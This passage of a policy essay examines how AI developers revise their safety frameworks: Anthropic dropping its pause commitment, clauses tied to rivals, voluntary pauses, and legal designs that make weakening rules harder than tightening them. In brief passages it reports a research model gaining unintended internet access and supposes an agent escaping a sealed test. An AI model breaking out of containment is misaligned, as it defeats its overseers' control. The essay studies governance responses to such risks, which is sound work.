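|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months of improvements to a model before a full reassessment, up from three | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Both |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk and says it may relax safeguards if a rival's are weaker | Looser |
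| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from those its security must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause and adds regular risk reports | Both |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI bans live internet access during frontier training | Tighter |

Anthropic had good reasons for some of the loosening. It said the three-month schedule had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. The May 2025 change looks worse because Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. It argued that the main danger was many people misusing the model, not an insider stealing it. That may be right, but an outside body would at least have asked why Anthropic hadn't noticed this earlier.

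Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, but the trust can't veto a change. Anthropic lists four more versions of the policy after February, the last from July 8, 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing what changed.

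By then the trust had gained the power to approve outside reviewers and to request a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had also stopped guaranteeing unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026.

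Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory study ended, stronger models were available.
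- The federal government had done little about AI safety.
- Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND report said that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

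Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

Williams and Freund were also negative at first in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company was seriously worried, while a report of high risk would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

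Williams and Freund eventually took a more positive view of the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

Their argument gives good reason to doubt the old promise, but it also casts doubt on any promise that a company can withdraw on its own. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued. It therefore dropped the commitment before finding out what disadvantages keeping it would bring.

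### Clauses tied to rivals

The old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote in the 2023 policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader, applying if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

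OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. To relax a safeguard, OpenAI must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

These clauses are sensible if a strict safeguard would only move customers to a less careful company. But they depend on what each company believes about its rivals, and rivals keep much of their security secret. Suppose two companies start with equally strong safeguards, scored at 100, and each underestimates the other's by 10%. The first relaxes to 90 to match its estimate of the second. The second then estimates the first's score as 81 and relaxes to that. After six such moves the score is 53, although neither company wanted to be less careful than the other. A promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents this decline only if the promised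 margin is larger than the error.

Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals' were weak. It now promises a more modest level and will do more in certain cases. For example, if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such a case applies. When it doesn't know enough about its rivals, only the modest promise applies, whereas the old policy would have kept the stronger one in force.

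### Voluntary pauses

Companies can also tighten their rules faster than any government. Besides its two-week pause in August 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI keeps testing the barriers with its strongest models. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must argue in writing, with evidence, that a model is safe, and the company reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

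Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security, and that Amodei said the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

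These pauses are evidence that a company can sometimes pause unilaterally despite competition. But they were short and came after embarrassing incidents or during heavy public criticism, and the companies could end them whenever they liked.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the EU both require explanations for changes. The EU's rules come from the safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice.

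| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Publish a material change within 30 days | Give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it |
| Reasons | A published justification | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed |
| Approval in advance | None | None |
| Limit on weakening | None | The framework must remain at least state of the art |

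Under California's SB 53, a developer can probably drop a commitment from its framework as long as it publishes a reason within 30 days. If the framework requires an outside tester to check every new model, the state can fine the developer for skipping the test, but probably not if the developer first deleted the requirement and published its reason on time. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic said in December 2025 that, under SB 53, companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", which leaves room for abandoning them publicly.

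A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Making promises enforceable may therefore encourage companies to promise less.

Outside audits don't necessarily prevent weak frameworks. The Illinois audits check whether developers comply with their frameworks, so a weaker framework is easier to pass. Under the draft Great American AI Act, licensed verifiers would also assess whether the framework is adequate. The EU can already object to a framework's content, because its AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks.

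### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

Legislators can use different procedures for the two directions. Several existing laws do this.

Under one arrangement, an official can tighten the rules immediately, but the change lapses unless a slower process confirms it. American drug scheduling works roughly like this.

A duty to explain rule changes publicly is much stronger when a court can reject bad reasons. In 1981 the US government cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court rejected the cancellation in 1983, finding that the government had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. SB 53 doesn't provide for this kind of court review, but public records still help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that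 the company has completed or changed, so outsiders can see whether the company made a goal easier.

A law can be made harder to weaken than to strengthen. California voters approved a privacy law in 2020 that legislators can amend by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. Voters must approve any other change. Legislators can't easily protect their own statutes this way, since a later majority can repeal a requirement for a larger one. But they can require a larger majority within an agency to weaken its rules.

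A law can forbid a regulator from weakening its own rules, as US law does for the Energy Department's appliance efficiency standards. In January 2001 the department issued a standard requiring air conditioners to be 30% more efficient, and the next administration tried to replace it with a 20% requirement. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no power to do so.

The FRONTIER Act would favour loosening instead, since officials could raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

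### A false alarm and a true one

Imagine a five-member AI commission that lets developers test agents with live internet access if staff watch the logs. Three members can tighten this rule immediately for up to 90 days. An outside panel then examines the evidence. Making the change permanent requires a public consultation and a second vote, again with three members in favor. Weakening a permanent rule requires four votes, or three if the panel finds that the rule was based on a factual mistake.

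In March, an evaluator reports that an agent escaped from a sealed test and reached the internet. The next day the commission bans live internet access in tests of all comparable agents. The ban costs eight developers $2 million each per week.

Suppose the alarm is false. The panel discovers that the evaluator's staff had left a working password in the test files, and that much weaker agents could use it too. The commission lifts the ban after six weeks, by which time the ban has cost $96 million. If the commission had done nothing, the ban would have lapsed after 90 days and cost about $206 million.

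Now suppose the alarm is true. The panel reproduces the escape at three developers, without a password. The ban stays in force while the commission consults, and in June three members vote to make it permanent. Two years later, better containment software is available and three members want to allow internet access again, but three votes aren't enough to relax the rule. After a six-month trial at two developers produces no escapes, a fourth member agrees and the commission relaxes it.

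In March, the commission can't know whether the alarm is true, but the ban's expiry date makes it reasonable to act on weak evidence. If a real danger would cause $2 billion of damage before an ordinary rule could take effect, a six-week ban is worth its cost when more than about one alarm in twenty is true. If the ban could not lapse, a false alarm would cost $832 million a year, so about two alarms in five would have to be true to justify even the first year.

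The four-vote requirement has its own cost. Suppose each member independently judges correctly, 70% of the time, whether a rule is still needed.

| Chance that the commission... | With three votes | With four votes |
|---|---|---|
| removes an outdated rule | 84% | 53% |
| removes a rule that is still needed | 16% | 3% |

Requiring four votes to remove a rule prevents most bad removals but also blocks many good ones. That is a good trade if losing a needed rule could lead to a catastrophe and keeping an outdated one only wastes money. But the members would hear the same lobbyists and read the same reports, so they would often make the same mistakes, and the extra vote would help less.

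### Do one-way rules pile up?

If officials can add rules easily but find them hard to remove, rules will accumulate, and some will be wrong. Officials may also hesitate to adopt a useful rule because they know it will be hard to remove.

American food law shows how long a mistake can last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and in 1992 an appeals court held that officials could not exempt pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk. Congress replaced the ban for pesticides in 1996, but a similar ban for colourings remains. In January 2025 the FDA used it to prohibit the dye Red No. 3, although the agency said that the way the dye causes cancer in rats does not occur in humans.

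Officials may also get around a one-way rule. In 2020 the Energy Department created a new category for fast dishwashers that was exempt from the existing efficiency standards.

Defenders of one-way rules can answer that legislators should allow for mistakes from the start. American law generally forbids weaker limits when a factory renews its water pollution permit, but it makes exceptions for technical mistakes and some kinds of new information. Legislators can also set rules to expire. Or they can ban weakening the result but leave the method open, so that a developer could replace an old safeguard with a better one. The EU takes this approach when it lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list only if the overall level of protection stays the same.

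Under a one-way rule, someone still has to decide whether a replacement is as good as the original, and that should be a body that doesn't profit from the decision. Anthropic thought risk reports and public safety goals could reasonably replace a promise to pause that it might not have kept, but many of its critics strongly disagreed.
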